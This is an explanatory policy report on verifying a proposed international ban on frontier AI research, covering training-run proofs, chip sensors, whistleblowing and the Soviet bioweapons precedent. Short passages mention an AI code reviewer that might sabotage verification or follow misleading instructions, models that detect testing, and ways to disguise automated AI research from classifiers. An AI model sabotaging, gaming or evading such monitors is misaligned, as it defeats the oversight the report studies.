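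A data filter selects the documents a model learns from. Article II lists data curation among the methods used to create frontier models. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data accounted for more of the efficiency gain than better recipes did. A filter that greatly improved general-purpose models would therefore be an obvious target for the ban. But developers also use filters to remove private information or instructions for making weapons, and a hospital might use one to choose records for a diagnostic model. The code could be nearly identical in each case. The division would have to judge what the filter was for and which model would use it, and both could change after the research was finished.

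All three projects also depend on the words "significantly" and "dramatically", which the draft does not define. If the division allowed every improvement that saved less than a fifth of the computing power, ten such improvements could together still make training several times as efficient. If it restricted small improvements as well, it would have to supervise most of the field. The list of approved methods avoids this problem for large training runs, because inspectors only have to check whether a method is on it, but it does not help a researcher who wants to know whether an experiment is legal.

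### Objections and replies

Article VIII in effect creates a committee that decides which AI research to forbid. The drafters think some discretion is unavoidable, because researchers could escape a precise definition by developing a different kind of AI. They compare the committee to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes everyday decisions about what counts as a nuclear secret in the United States. But one member of the team has conceded that they lack good answers about the article's details. The draft sets no deadline for the committee's decisions and gives researchers no right of appeal. In the United States, a ban on publishing would therefore invite the objections that the judges in Bernstein's case raised against the encryption rules.

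The vagueness is especially dangerous because Article XII allows a state to use sabotage or military force, as a last resort, against an actor that is trying to develop ASI in violation of the agreement. Doing restricted research can be such a violation. Any response must be necessary and proportionate, and the Executive Council would review it afterwards. Even so, if two countries disagree about whether a laboratory's work is restricted, they could also disagree about whether one of them may attack the laboratory.

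The ban would probably also discourage legal research. The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but expect little harm outside AI. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But the major AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. Many of them would have to learn which research was banned, and a cautious university might avoid any legal project similar to banned ones.

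Some AI safety researchers who also want to slow AI development object that the ban would hold back their own work. They would prefer to continue under strict controls, because more capable models could help with safety research and would be more realistic to study. The drafters reply that a model capable of solving the hard problems might already be too dangerous to trust, and call relying on such help an irresponsible gamble. The two sides disagree about whether a model can be very useful for safety research while people can still control it. If it can, the ban would delay research needed to lift it safely.

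A government could misuse the same powers to watch or silence scientists. The drafters acknowledge this and propose narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unprecedented power. This argument is weakened by its assumption that somebody could make a superintelligence obey, which the drafters consider unlikely with present methods. The draft also leaves researchers exposed, because their home government may oversee their interviews with foreign inspectors, and few people would report a secret state programme in front of an official of that state. The drafters try to compensate with anonymous reporting channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

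Countries might refuse to join, or join and cheat. To press countries to join, the agreement would deny AI chips to nonmembers and add sanctions if that failed. A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. These measures would work best against projects that need many chips. The drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI with much less risk of detection. The founders would also be hard to discipline. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites need the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and its willingness to act alone. Researchers who have played through similar agreements in war games report that the agreements often broke down.

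The agreement has no end date. The drafters would lift the restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in controlling AI, experts agreed that the methods worked, and governments had strong protections against misuse. They argue that nobody knows how long this will take, and that governments could end a long halt early. Members would review the agreement every three years, but both founders would have to approve any amendment. Either one could therefore keep the ban in place after the other had decided it was safe to proceed.

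Many people also reject the premise that the danger justifies a halt. The drafters consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, and note that experts disagree widely about the probability. People who think it is far lower will give more weight to the medical and economic benefits that a halt would delay. Even if the probability is 10%, the case for a halt depends on how much the agreement would reduce it. If careful countries complied while a reckless one continued in secret, the ban could make the outcome worse.

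### What the United States and China have discussed

MIRI expects any such agreement to develop in stages. The two governments would first make joint promises about the use of AI and begin to track chips and research at home. They would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits that each could verify.

The actual talks are still at an early stage. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he added the exchange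 of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" to these topics, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Washington calls its AI talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name can mislead readers of the MIRI draft because Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). By Bessent's account, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also mentions a deal on minimum safety rules, but gives no details. None of these accounts mentions a limit on research or on the size of training runs.

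A research ban looks unlikely to follow soon. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that in Shenzhen, Trump described AI as almost entirely positive and said the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. The two countries are also moving away from the draft's central bargain, in which China would accept inspections in return for continued access to AI chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and the Chinese government objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

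## Checking declared laboratories for forbidden improvements

Inspectors under the draft agreement would have to decide whether a developer had found or used a forbidden method. In June 2026 Scher, one of the drafters, published a catalogue of 28 mechanisms that could help inspectors do this. He does not settle which research an agreement should forbid.

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state could run a secret project with hidden data centres and professional security. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, skilled at AI and generally law-abiding, could break the rules at offices the inspectors already visit. Academics and other groups with few resources could continue forbidden research out of conviction, though they would probably progress slowly unless they found an entirely new approach to AI.

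Eight of the mechanisms, including whistleblowing and intelligence gathering, are meant to find covert projects, meaning restricted research that inspectors don't know about. Twelve apply to declared organisations, which are developers that have made themselves known to inspectors and accepted monitoring. Five apply to monitored chips, whose location inspectors know and whose use they can check. The last three are meant to stop dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. Scher informally ranked the mechanisms within each group by their benefits and drawbacks.

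A declared company is probably the easiest violator to inspect, because it has premises, records, customers and a lot to lose. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. But a declared company employs the people best able to improve AI.

### Code, plans and papers

Scher puts AI-assisted code review first among the checks on declared organisations. An AI system would read all the developer's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and report only signs of restricted research. If an engineer changed the way a program adjusts a model's weights and described the change as a bug fix, the system might detect that the change matches no known method. It could read far more than a team of human inspectors, who would not have to see the code.

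An AI reviewer would miss any code that never reached it, so inspectors would need proof that the review happened every time and covered everything. The system could also misjudge what it read, follow misleading instructions or, as Scher warns, sabotage the verification. Programmers already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws, which suggests that a basic version could be ready soon. A good version would be harder to build, because recognising that an unfamiliar technique would make training more efficient takes much of the skill needed to invent one. Inspectors might therefore need the kind of AI system that other measures in the catalogue are meant to stop anyone from building.

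Human auditors could also work inside the company full-time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company could sit in on meetings, ask why a team had doubled its use of chips, and compare what people were doing with what they had reported. But AI research is harder to observe than a reactor, because researchers can discuss a forbidden idea in private. A government could set up such a programme quickly if it could find the staff, but anyone able to recognise a new training method would come from the small pool of experts that developers hire from, and might later go back to work for one of them.

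Five cheaper checks rely more on what the company and its employees disclose or record.

| Check | What inspectors examine | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of research plans | Proposals, before work starts | Forbidden projects that a team proposes by mistake | Unregistered projects and unexpected results | Medical research has similar reviews, but they are slow |
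| Pre-publication review | Papers, before release | Forbidden methods about to become public | Methods the company uses and never publishes | Nuclear and patent law offer precedents |
| Staff attestations | Signed statements that no restricted research is active or planned | A refusal to sign | Lies, and work the signatories don't know about | Cheap and available now |
| Records on request | Selected meeting notes, code changes and logs of chip use | Records that don't fit the company's products | Anything nobody wrote down | Chemical weapons inspectors already use such records |
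| Monitoring of work devices | Activity on employees' computers | Unreported experiments and file transfers | Conversations and work on personal devices | Many employers use the software, but without outside inspectors |

Registration is more useful than the table suggests, because a company that registers its plans and then does something else can't claim that it misunderstood the rules. However, a company can't register a discovery it doesn't expect, such as the interpretability team's accidental saving in the previous section.

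Scher suggests that at least five people from different divisions sign attestations. His model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of American companies to certify their accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. But an accountant can trace money across a company, while a researcher may know nothing about other teams' work. At the higher security levels that RAND describes, five employees could sign truthfully without knowing that a sixth was breaking the rules.

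If an agreement also restricts research on better AI chips, as the MIRI draft does, that restriction is easier to check than one on algorithms. Chip designers depend on a few software suppliers and a handful of manufacturers, whereas a better algorithm doesn't need to be manufactured. Inspectors could work with both the suppliers and the manufacturers, and could take a finished chip apart to see whether it performs better than the rules allow.

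### AI systems that do the research

As AI takes over the work of designing, coding and testing better AI systems, inspectors will have to monitor it as well as the human staff. Scher proposes running classifiers, programs that sort material into categories, on everything that passes through a model on monitored chips. They would examine users' requests, the model's tool use and its answers, and flag any work on forbidden methods. An automated researcher does all its work on chips, so inspectors could in principle have a complete record of it, which they will never have for a human. Monitoring AI systems intensively also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way.

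Many AI companies already use classifiers to detect prohibited uses of their models. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the prohibited uses, but hard to prove to an outsider that the classifiers cover every relevant chip. Users or models could disguise the work, or run an automated researcher on a small unmonitored cluster. The classifiers would also have to distinguish restricted research from ordinary programming for customers, much of which involves AI code.

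Inspectors could instead require monitored chips to run only approved models that can't do restricted research. Developers might remove the relevant material from a model's training data or train the model to refuse such work. Scher doesn't consider these methods robust, because testers currently can't prove that a model lacks an ability, only that it has one. The chips would also have to produce proof of which model they were running. The closest precedent is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

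### Following one training run

The draft agreement would let a company train a medical model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP if inspectors approved the run and the company used only listed methods. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a way to verify such a run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops and tests part of it.

The company first freezes its code, settings and training data, and gives the inspector a hash of each, which is a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. The inspector therefore learns nothing about the contents at this stage, but can later confirm that the company has not altered them.

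Choi and colleagues add a safeguard against false records. A training run starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. A dishonest company could try to choose the starting point or the order so that a false record led to its finished model. They prevent this by calculating the seed, the number that determines all the random choices, from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

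H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the pieces of training data, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a random number that the company picks. If the company later replaced a single document in its declaration, the seed would change. This would change the starting weights and the order of all the data, so the record would no longer match the model.

During training, the company regularly saves full copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as most developers already do. In Shavit's design, each chip also records a hash of the weights in its own memory at random moments, about once every ten days. The company cannot predict when this will happen, so it cannot swap in innocuous weights just beforehand.

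After the run, the inspector checks that the code and data match the original hashes and that the chips' records match the checkpoints. The inspector must also confirm that this code and data really produced this model. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, but Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test. A language model predicts a text better just after training on it, and the effect then fades. For a piece of data d and weights W, they measure

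M(d, W) = average loss on unseen data − loss on d

where "loss" is the model's prediction error. If the company trained on a document between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, M should jump between those two. Using a sample of 1% of the data, the new tests add about 1.3% to the cost of training.

The inspector then repeats some segments of the run, starting each from one checkpoint and checking whether the declared code and data lead to the next. Slight variations in the hardware prevent an exact match, so the inspector has to allow a margin. Choosing segments at random is more likely to catch large deceptions than small ones. If a run has 1,000 segments and the company departed from its declaration in 50 of them, repeating 45 at random will catch at least one departure about 90% of the time. If it departed in only two, the chance is about 9%.

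Finally, a reviewer compares the methods in the code with the approved list. This step is necessary because the earlier ones verify only that the company did what it declared. But the reviewer couldn't detect some improvements this way. The Chinchilla correction would appear only as a smaller model and a larger dataset, both ordinary settings. A forbidden data filter would run before training, so the reviewer would see the chosen documents but not the program that chose them. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated training data or the subjects it may cover, but admits that defining a forbidden improvement in data would be difficult.

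Even so, Scher considers this kind of review one of the most valuable mechanisms in the catalogue. If inspectors monitor nearly all the large clusters, anyone who discovers a better method in a small secret laboratory must either submit the code for review or settle for a much smaller run.

Choi and colleagues tested their methods on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on other models with up to a billion, all tiny by current standards. They detected records spliced together from two runs and records with invented checkpoints, but could not reliably detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments or very small changes to the weights. Their safeguard also requires the company to know its data in advance, which rules out reinforcement learning, where a model generates much of its training data during training. Shavit left the same problem open. This gap is serious because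 developers train reasoning models largely this way, and inspectors could not use the MIRI draft's cap on post-training to determine which method a company used.

More recent projects apply similar ideas in simpler settings. *AIBoMGen* (January 2026), a prototype training service, signs and hashes the inputs and outputs of each job so that anyone can later check whether they have changed. It supports only basic tasks on tables and images. In *OVIG* (2026), a company that trains a model for a customer commits to a record of the run, and a committee then repeats randomly chosen parts. The company is paid only if every part passes. However, the customer must first publish the full training task, which no developer with a secret method would do.

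### Watching the chips

Even a perfect check of the declared run would not show that the company had done nothing else with its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three rely on people, for instance through interviews. The other three rely on security features inside the chips, on devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and on sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The layers are for overseeing thousands of chips over several months, and Baker and colleagues do not claim they would work on small experiments.

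The features inside the chips could give the most detailed evidence. "Secure boot" allows a chip to start only with approved system software, and that software could make the chip log its activities. The chip could then sign a certificate stating that a particular model came from particular code and data. Developers have already built and published a limited version of such certificates. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector run an agreed test on a company's model without the inspector seeing the model or the company seeing the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

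Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies, and a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. The US and Chinese governments would also have to worry about whoever designed and made the chips. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

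Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security and attach them to existing chips. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips, and inspectors would check whether the declared work accounted for it. Inspectors could also use power sensors to estimate the total computation in a data centre and compare it with the declared total. Baker and colleagues list unsolved engineering problems for each approach and expect all three chip-based layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress.

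Accounting for total computation is inherently poor at detecting research, because experiments can be small enough to fit within the margin of error. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s at 40% of their maximum speed for 30 days, performing about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the inspectors' estimate is accurate to within 5%, the company could hide 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is half the draft agreement's limit for a single run, and more than 10,000 times what the Transformer's inventors used for their experiments.

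Researchers have begun to test whether physical measurements can distinguish training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Its classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when training was disguised in the hardest ways, which were not in the data used to develop the classifier.

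The results assume that the readings are genuine. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that software under the operator's control collects them, so a dishonest operator could report false ones. An inspector could avoid this by attaching a sensor to the power cable. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested such a sensor on one Nvidia H200. He recorded the current during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different from it. Scher and a colleague had suggested this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and it spares the inspector from having to anticipate every disguise. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

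That is a strong result for a single chip running a small model, but it would be hard to scale up. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which would reveal a large training run but not a small experiment. Kimpson also found that if the operator secretly trained a model during the initial recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training with no sign of failure. He did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise in response to the monitor.

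Physical inspection could catch tampering with the chips themselves, but it too works best against large runs. Shavit calculated that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year, chosen at random from 10 million worldwide, to have a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. That would take 232 inspectors, compared with the roughly 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections needed is inversely proportional to the size of the run, so for a run of 10²² FLOP, the size at which monitoring begins in the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to examine every chip in the world about twice a month. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a dangerous capability threefold each year, the number of inspections needed to guard against it would also triple each year.

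Even a perfect sensor would show only that a chip was training a model. If the rules permit some training, a forbidden experiment may use as much power as a lawful one. Scher therefore expects such measurements to work well only if the rules ban all new training.

### Unexplained gains in capability

Inspectors who can't see how a company trains its models can still test the models. If an agreement limits both computing power and methods, capabilities should more or less stop improving. A model that performs much better than expected from its declared computing power may therefore have benefited from hidden computation, better data or a forbidden algorithm.

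The difficulty is that honest models also differ from the prediction. As an illustration, suppose that they scatter around the predicted level by a factor of two in effective compute (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). A model that performs as if it had used four times its declared compute is then two standard deviations above the prediction. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the share of honest models at or above that level is

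P(Z > log 4 / log 2) = P(Z > 2) ≈ 2.3%

where Z is the distance from the prediction in standard deviations. If inspectors review 100 honest models, they should expect two or three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 90%. They could reduce the number by waiting for an eightfold excess, but they would then miss more violations.

| Efficiency gain from a hidden method | Chance of an alarm at a fourfold excess | Chance of an alarm at an eightfold excess |
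|---|---|---|
| None (honest developer) | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 2-fold | 16% | 2.3% |
| 4-fold | 50% | 16% |
| 8-fold | 84% | 50% |

Small improvements would be very hard to detect. If the alarm were set at a fourfold excess, a 1.2-fold gain, which Amodei describes as routine, would raise the chance of triggering it only from 2.3% to about 4%. A company could accumulate several such gains before inspectors had reason to suspect anything. Alarms would also be hard to interpret. If five models in 100 had used a hidden fourfold improvement, only about half of the alarms would be genuine.

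The real scatter might well be larger than in this example, since Mertens and colleagues found far wider gaps in efficiency even between models from the same company. If one standard deviation were a factor of four, 16% of models without forbidden improvements would exceed the prediction by at least a factor of four. An agreement with a fixed list of methods might reduce the variation, but nobody can measure that effect in advance.

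Scher treats such a result only as a reason to investigate further. Researchers still can't reliably predict which abilities a given amount of training will produce, and some models detect when they are being tested, which makes their scores harder to trust. The rules would also have to give inspectors access to models before release, including those a company keeps for internal use.

### When the inspector learns the secret

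An inspector who reads a company's code to check for forbidden methods also learns its permitted secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this kind of conflict as a general obstacle to arms control, because monitoring that shows enough to prove compliance may also show enough to weaken the country that accepts it. The problem is especially direct with algorithms. An inspector who counts missiles learns how many there are and perhaps where they are, but one who understands a training method can take away the method itself.

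The methods of Choi and colleagues require the company to hand over its data, weights and code to an inspector it trusts to protect them. A national regulator might protect them well enough with security clearances and criminal penalties for leaks. Rival governments are unlikely to trust each other in this way, yet the MIRI draft would have American and Chinese officials approve the training code of each other's companies. An inspectorate that reviewed every developer's code would also hold the best collection of training methods in the world, which would make it an obvious target for spies.

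In principle, a company could use cryptography to prove mathematically that it had run an approved program, without revealing the program or the data. But in 2023, Shavit and his co-authors judged such techniques far too slow for large training runs. Confidential Computing is much faster, but both sides would have to trust the chip that protects the program and data.

Shavit's alternative is a data centre that both sides have checked, with no connection to the outside world. The company first gives the inspector only hashes of its code, data and checkpoints. It later brings the files themselves to the facility, where a program that both sides have approved confirms the hashes, repeats parts of the training and reports whether the run passed, without showing the inspector the files. This seems the most promising way to check facts such as the size of a run or the identity of its data. But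 somebody has to build the facility and keep it compatible with each developer's hardware, and both governments have to be confident that nobody has tampered with its chips.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would hash all the data entering and leaving an AI data centre. It is meant to avoid the need for jointly trusted chips in one part of the process. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and an optical splitter would let the company see exactly what the inspector received. Later, the inspector could pick hashes at random and demand that the company submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 such demands would have a 96% chance of exposing it. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues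 think a small team could produce a demonstration version in a few months.

Their design protects better against secret models than against secret methods. It aims to stop the results of a forbidden computation from leaving the data centre unnoticed, though it would not stop the computation itself. A model that takes up a terabyte would be hard to smuggle out, but the result of a research experiment may be a single fact that an employee could remember, such as which of two training methods works better.

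Verification in a shared facility also still requires judgement. A program can confirm that a training run matched its declaration, but deciding whether the code contains a significant improvement may require understanding it. An AI reviewer inside the facility could do this and report only "pass" or "fail", which would reveal very little. The company would probably dispute a "fail", and an appeal might require a human expert to read the code.

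The list of approved methods creates a similar problem before any inspection takes place. Many developers will already have secret methods when an agreement begins. For them to keep using these methods, the inspectors must add them to the list, which requires somebody to describe them. A list of hashes would keep the contents secret but identify only exact copies, so an engineer who changed one line of an approved program would have to apply again. Allowing only published methods would also protect the developers' secrets, but forbid them to use their best work.

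## Finding research projects that nobody has declared

Code reviews, resident auditors and power sensors can only catch developers that inspectors already know about. A government that wanted to break a research ban could hide the entire project. The Soviet Union hid a banned biological weapons program for nearly two decades.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which came into force in March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or transfer biological weapons. According to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, a British draft had also banned research and provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. When it ratified the convention, the Soviet government declared that it had no biological weapons.

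In fact the Soviet Union was building by far the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the decision to build it to 1969 to 1971, when Soviet biology lagged well behind the West's. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, argued that genetic engineering could produce better weapons, apparently because military money was the quickest way to modernise his field. In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under civilian cover, plus five military facilities.

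Biopreparat's institutes used post office box numbers as addresses and had several layers of cover story. Local people heard that an institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of its work. Staff with some access heard that it was developing defences against biological attack. At Vector, the main institute for viruses, only 30 of the 4,200 employees had clearance to know that the work was offensive. Many others must have guessed. Igor Domaradski, who headed Biopreparat's research council, later said that only a child could have failed to see what the work was for. Biopreparat's scientists claim that nobody told them about the Biological Weapons Convention. *Pravda* reported that it had come into force but did not print the articles containing the ban, and KGB officers told staff that the United States was doing the same research.

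In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a weapons facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. David Kelly (2002) writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* that the leak alerted Western governments but led to no concerted response. By the mid-1980s British and American intelligence agencies had gathered a good deal of evidence of an offensive programme. But the matter reached presidents and prime ministers only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, about 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

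Britain and the United States challenged Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and he agreed to let their experts visit four Biopreparat institutes. The two sides negotiated the terms for so long that the institutes had time to clean up and prepare their stories. When the visitors arrived in January 1991, officials at one institute invoked a quarantine to keep them out of the plague laboratory. At Vector, technicians admitted they were studying smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, staff said the sealed milling machines were for grinding salt. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, took part in these visits on the Soviet side. He defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed the deception.

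That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation, ordered an end to the programme and agreed to further visits. The British government later told the UK Parliament that officials had visited four Russian facilities under this agreement, in October 1993 and January 1994. According to Kelly, who took part in all the visits, the inspectors found test chambers, hardened production buildings and space for weapons-filling lines, but no "smoking gun". Russia never opened its military laboratories. It also insisted on visiting American companies, and the drug maker Pfizer let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly believes the industry's anger helped lead the United States to reject a verification protocol for the convention in 2001.

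The visits had stopped by then, and Russian officials again described the Soviet programme as defensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes two leading historians of the programme, who call the present situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory".

The prospect of inspections did have some effect. Soviet documents that CISSM describes show that by November 1986 the Politburo expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors onto Soviet sites, so it planned to destroy its biological stockpiles and filling lines. But it let advanced research continue. An inspector would have recognised a filling line, while much of the research could pass for vaccine work. Enforcing a ban on AI research would require detecting research, the activity that the Soviet leadership chose to continue.

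### Rewarding people who report

Pasechnik and Alibek had to leave their country to tell anyone what they knew. Scher ranks whistleblowing first among the ways to find covert AI projects, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes it as likely to be effective. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, so governments could start using it quickly.

Scher's model is the reward programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. It also lets them remain anonymous and protects them from retaliation. Baker and colleagues put the awards for 2023 at $600 million. Since no award exceeds 30% of the penalty, the informants who received them must have helped the SEC collect at least $2 billion.

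An AI programme could copy the size of these rewards but not the way the SEC funds them. A company that cheats investors pays a fine, and the informant receives a share. A government hiding a laboratory would pay nothing, so the agreement's members would have to fund the rewards themselves. Large rewards also tempt people to make false accusations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm an allegation independently.

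Informants also need a safe way to make contact. Encrypted messages do not protect someone who works under a camera or whose computer the employer has compromised. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send their staff to an office the inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could compare what they knew with the company's declarations on a screen hidden from both the company's representative and the inspector.

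This arrangement needs the employer's cooperation, so it would not reach the staff of a hidden laboratory. It might reach people who noticed part of the project, such as a chip supplier's employee who handled an odd order, or a researcher whom a former colleague tried to recruit. Covering everyone who might notice something would be impractical, because Amazon's cloud business and the chip manufacturer TSMC each employ about 100,000 people.

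Scher also proposes that world leaders publicly declare secret AI research a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration would make it harder for a government to tell its scientists, as the KGB did, that their secret work was a patriotic duty, though it would not prove that the government was complying.

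### How many people have to keep the secret

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence are the three layers of verification that Baker and colleagues call personnel-based. All three depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret, and AI projects have involved large groups. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. The companies count contributors differently, and the lists probably omit many people who would notice a violation, such as those who build the data centres.

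A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that n people know about a project, and that each has a probability p of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them reports it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person on a project independently has a 1% chance of exposing it within a year, a project of 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure in that year, and a project of 20 people has an 18% chance.

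| People who know | Exposed within a year (1% each) | Exposed within five years (1% each) | Exposed within a year (0.1% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 22% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 63% | 2% |
| 200 | 87% | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 1,254 (Gemini's contributors) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 71% |

Nobody knows the value of p, but the Soviet case suggests that it can be far below 1%. Suppose Vector had 30 fully informed employees throughout the 14 years before Pasechnik's defection. If each had a 1% chance of reporting it each year, there was only a 1.5% chance that all of them would keep quiet, and Vector was only one of about 50 civilian sites. But Soviet scientists could rarely travel or speak freely to foreigners, and an AI researcher in a more open country would find it much easier to report.

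The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The members of a secret project share an employer, guards and often beliefs about why the work is necessary. A government would choose people it trusted, and the arrest of one informant would frighten the rest.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government has picked a team so loyal that nobody will ever report the project, and a 50% chance that each member has a 2% yearly chance of reporting it. The average chance per member is 1%, but a project of 200 people has only a 49% chance of being exposed within a year, compared with 87% if each member independently had a 1% chance of reporting. Any shared influence of this kind lowers the chance of exposure for a given average. But people can also embolden one another, and a scandal that turned staff against the project would raise everyone's chance of reporting at once.

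The formula also assumes that any report exposes a project, but Western governments had evidence for years before they confronted Gorbachev. If the authorities believed only three in ten reports, a project of 200 people would have a 45% chance of exposure within a year, even with independent informants.

Automating AI research would reduce the number of people involved. If AI systems replaced 180 of the 200 people in the example, the yearly chance of exposure would drop from 87% to 18%. With only five people left, it would be 5%. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, for instance as managers or as the workers who build and maintain data centres. But some of those workers, such as electricians, may not know what the computers are being used for.

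They also suggest requiring developers to train automated researchers to refuse forbidden work and report it. Anyone starting a secret project would then need someone to remove this training, and that person might inform the authorities. However, one loyal engineer might be able to remove it alone.

### Interviews and lie detectors

Interviews can uncover a violation that nobody intends to report. At Vector, the technicians' admission about smallpox gave the visitors a contradiction to pursue, which they would have missed if they had spoken only to senior officials. Inspectors of AI projects could ask several people separately what they had worked on and which computers they had used, then compare the answers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. To protect trade secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit the questions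 to a list that both sides had approved.

People can prepare for such questions, so Scher suggests adding lie detection. The CIA and the NSA require all their staff to take polygraph tests. A polygraph records reactions such as pulse, breathing and sweating, which may come from fear as well as lying. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraph screening is reliable, and cites a 2003 review by the US National Research Council.

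Inspectors would struggle to find a few liars in a large population even with a much better test. Suppose a test catches 80% of liars and wrongly fails 10% of honest people. If inspectors tested 10,000 researchers, 20 of whom worked on a covert project, 16 of the 20 would fail, along with 998 innocent people. Only about one in 63 of those who failed would be guilty, and four members of the project would pass. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but in this example almost everyone investigated would be innocent.

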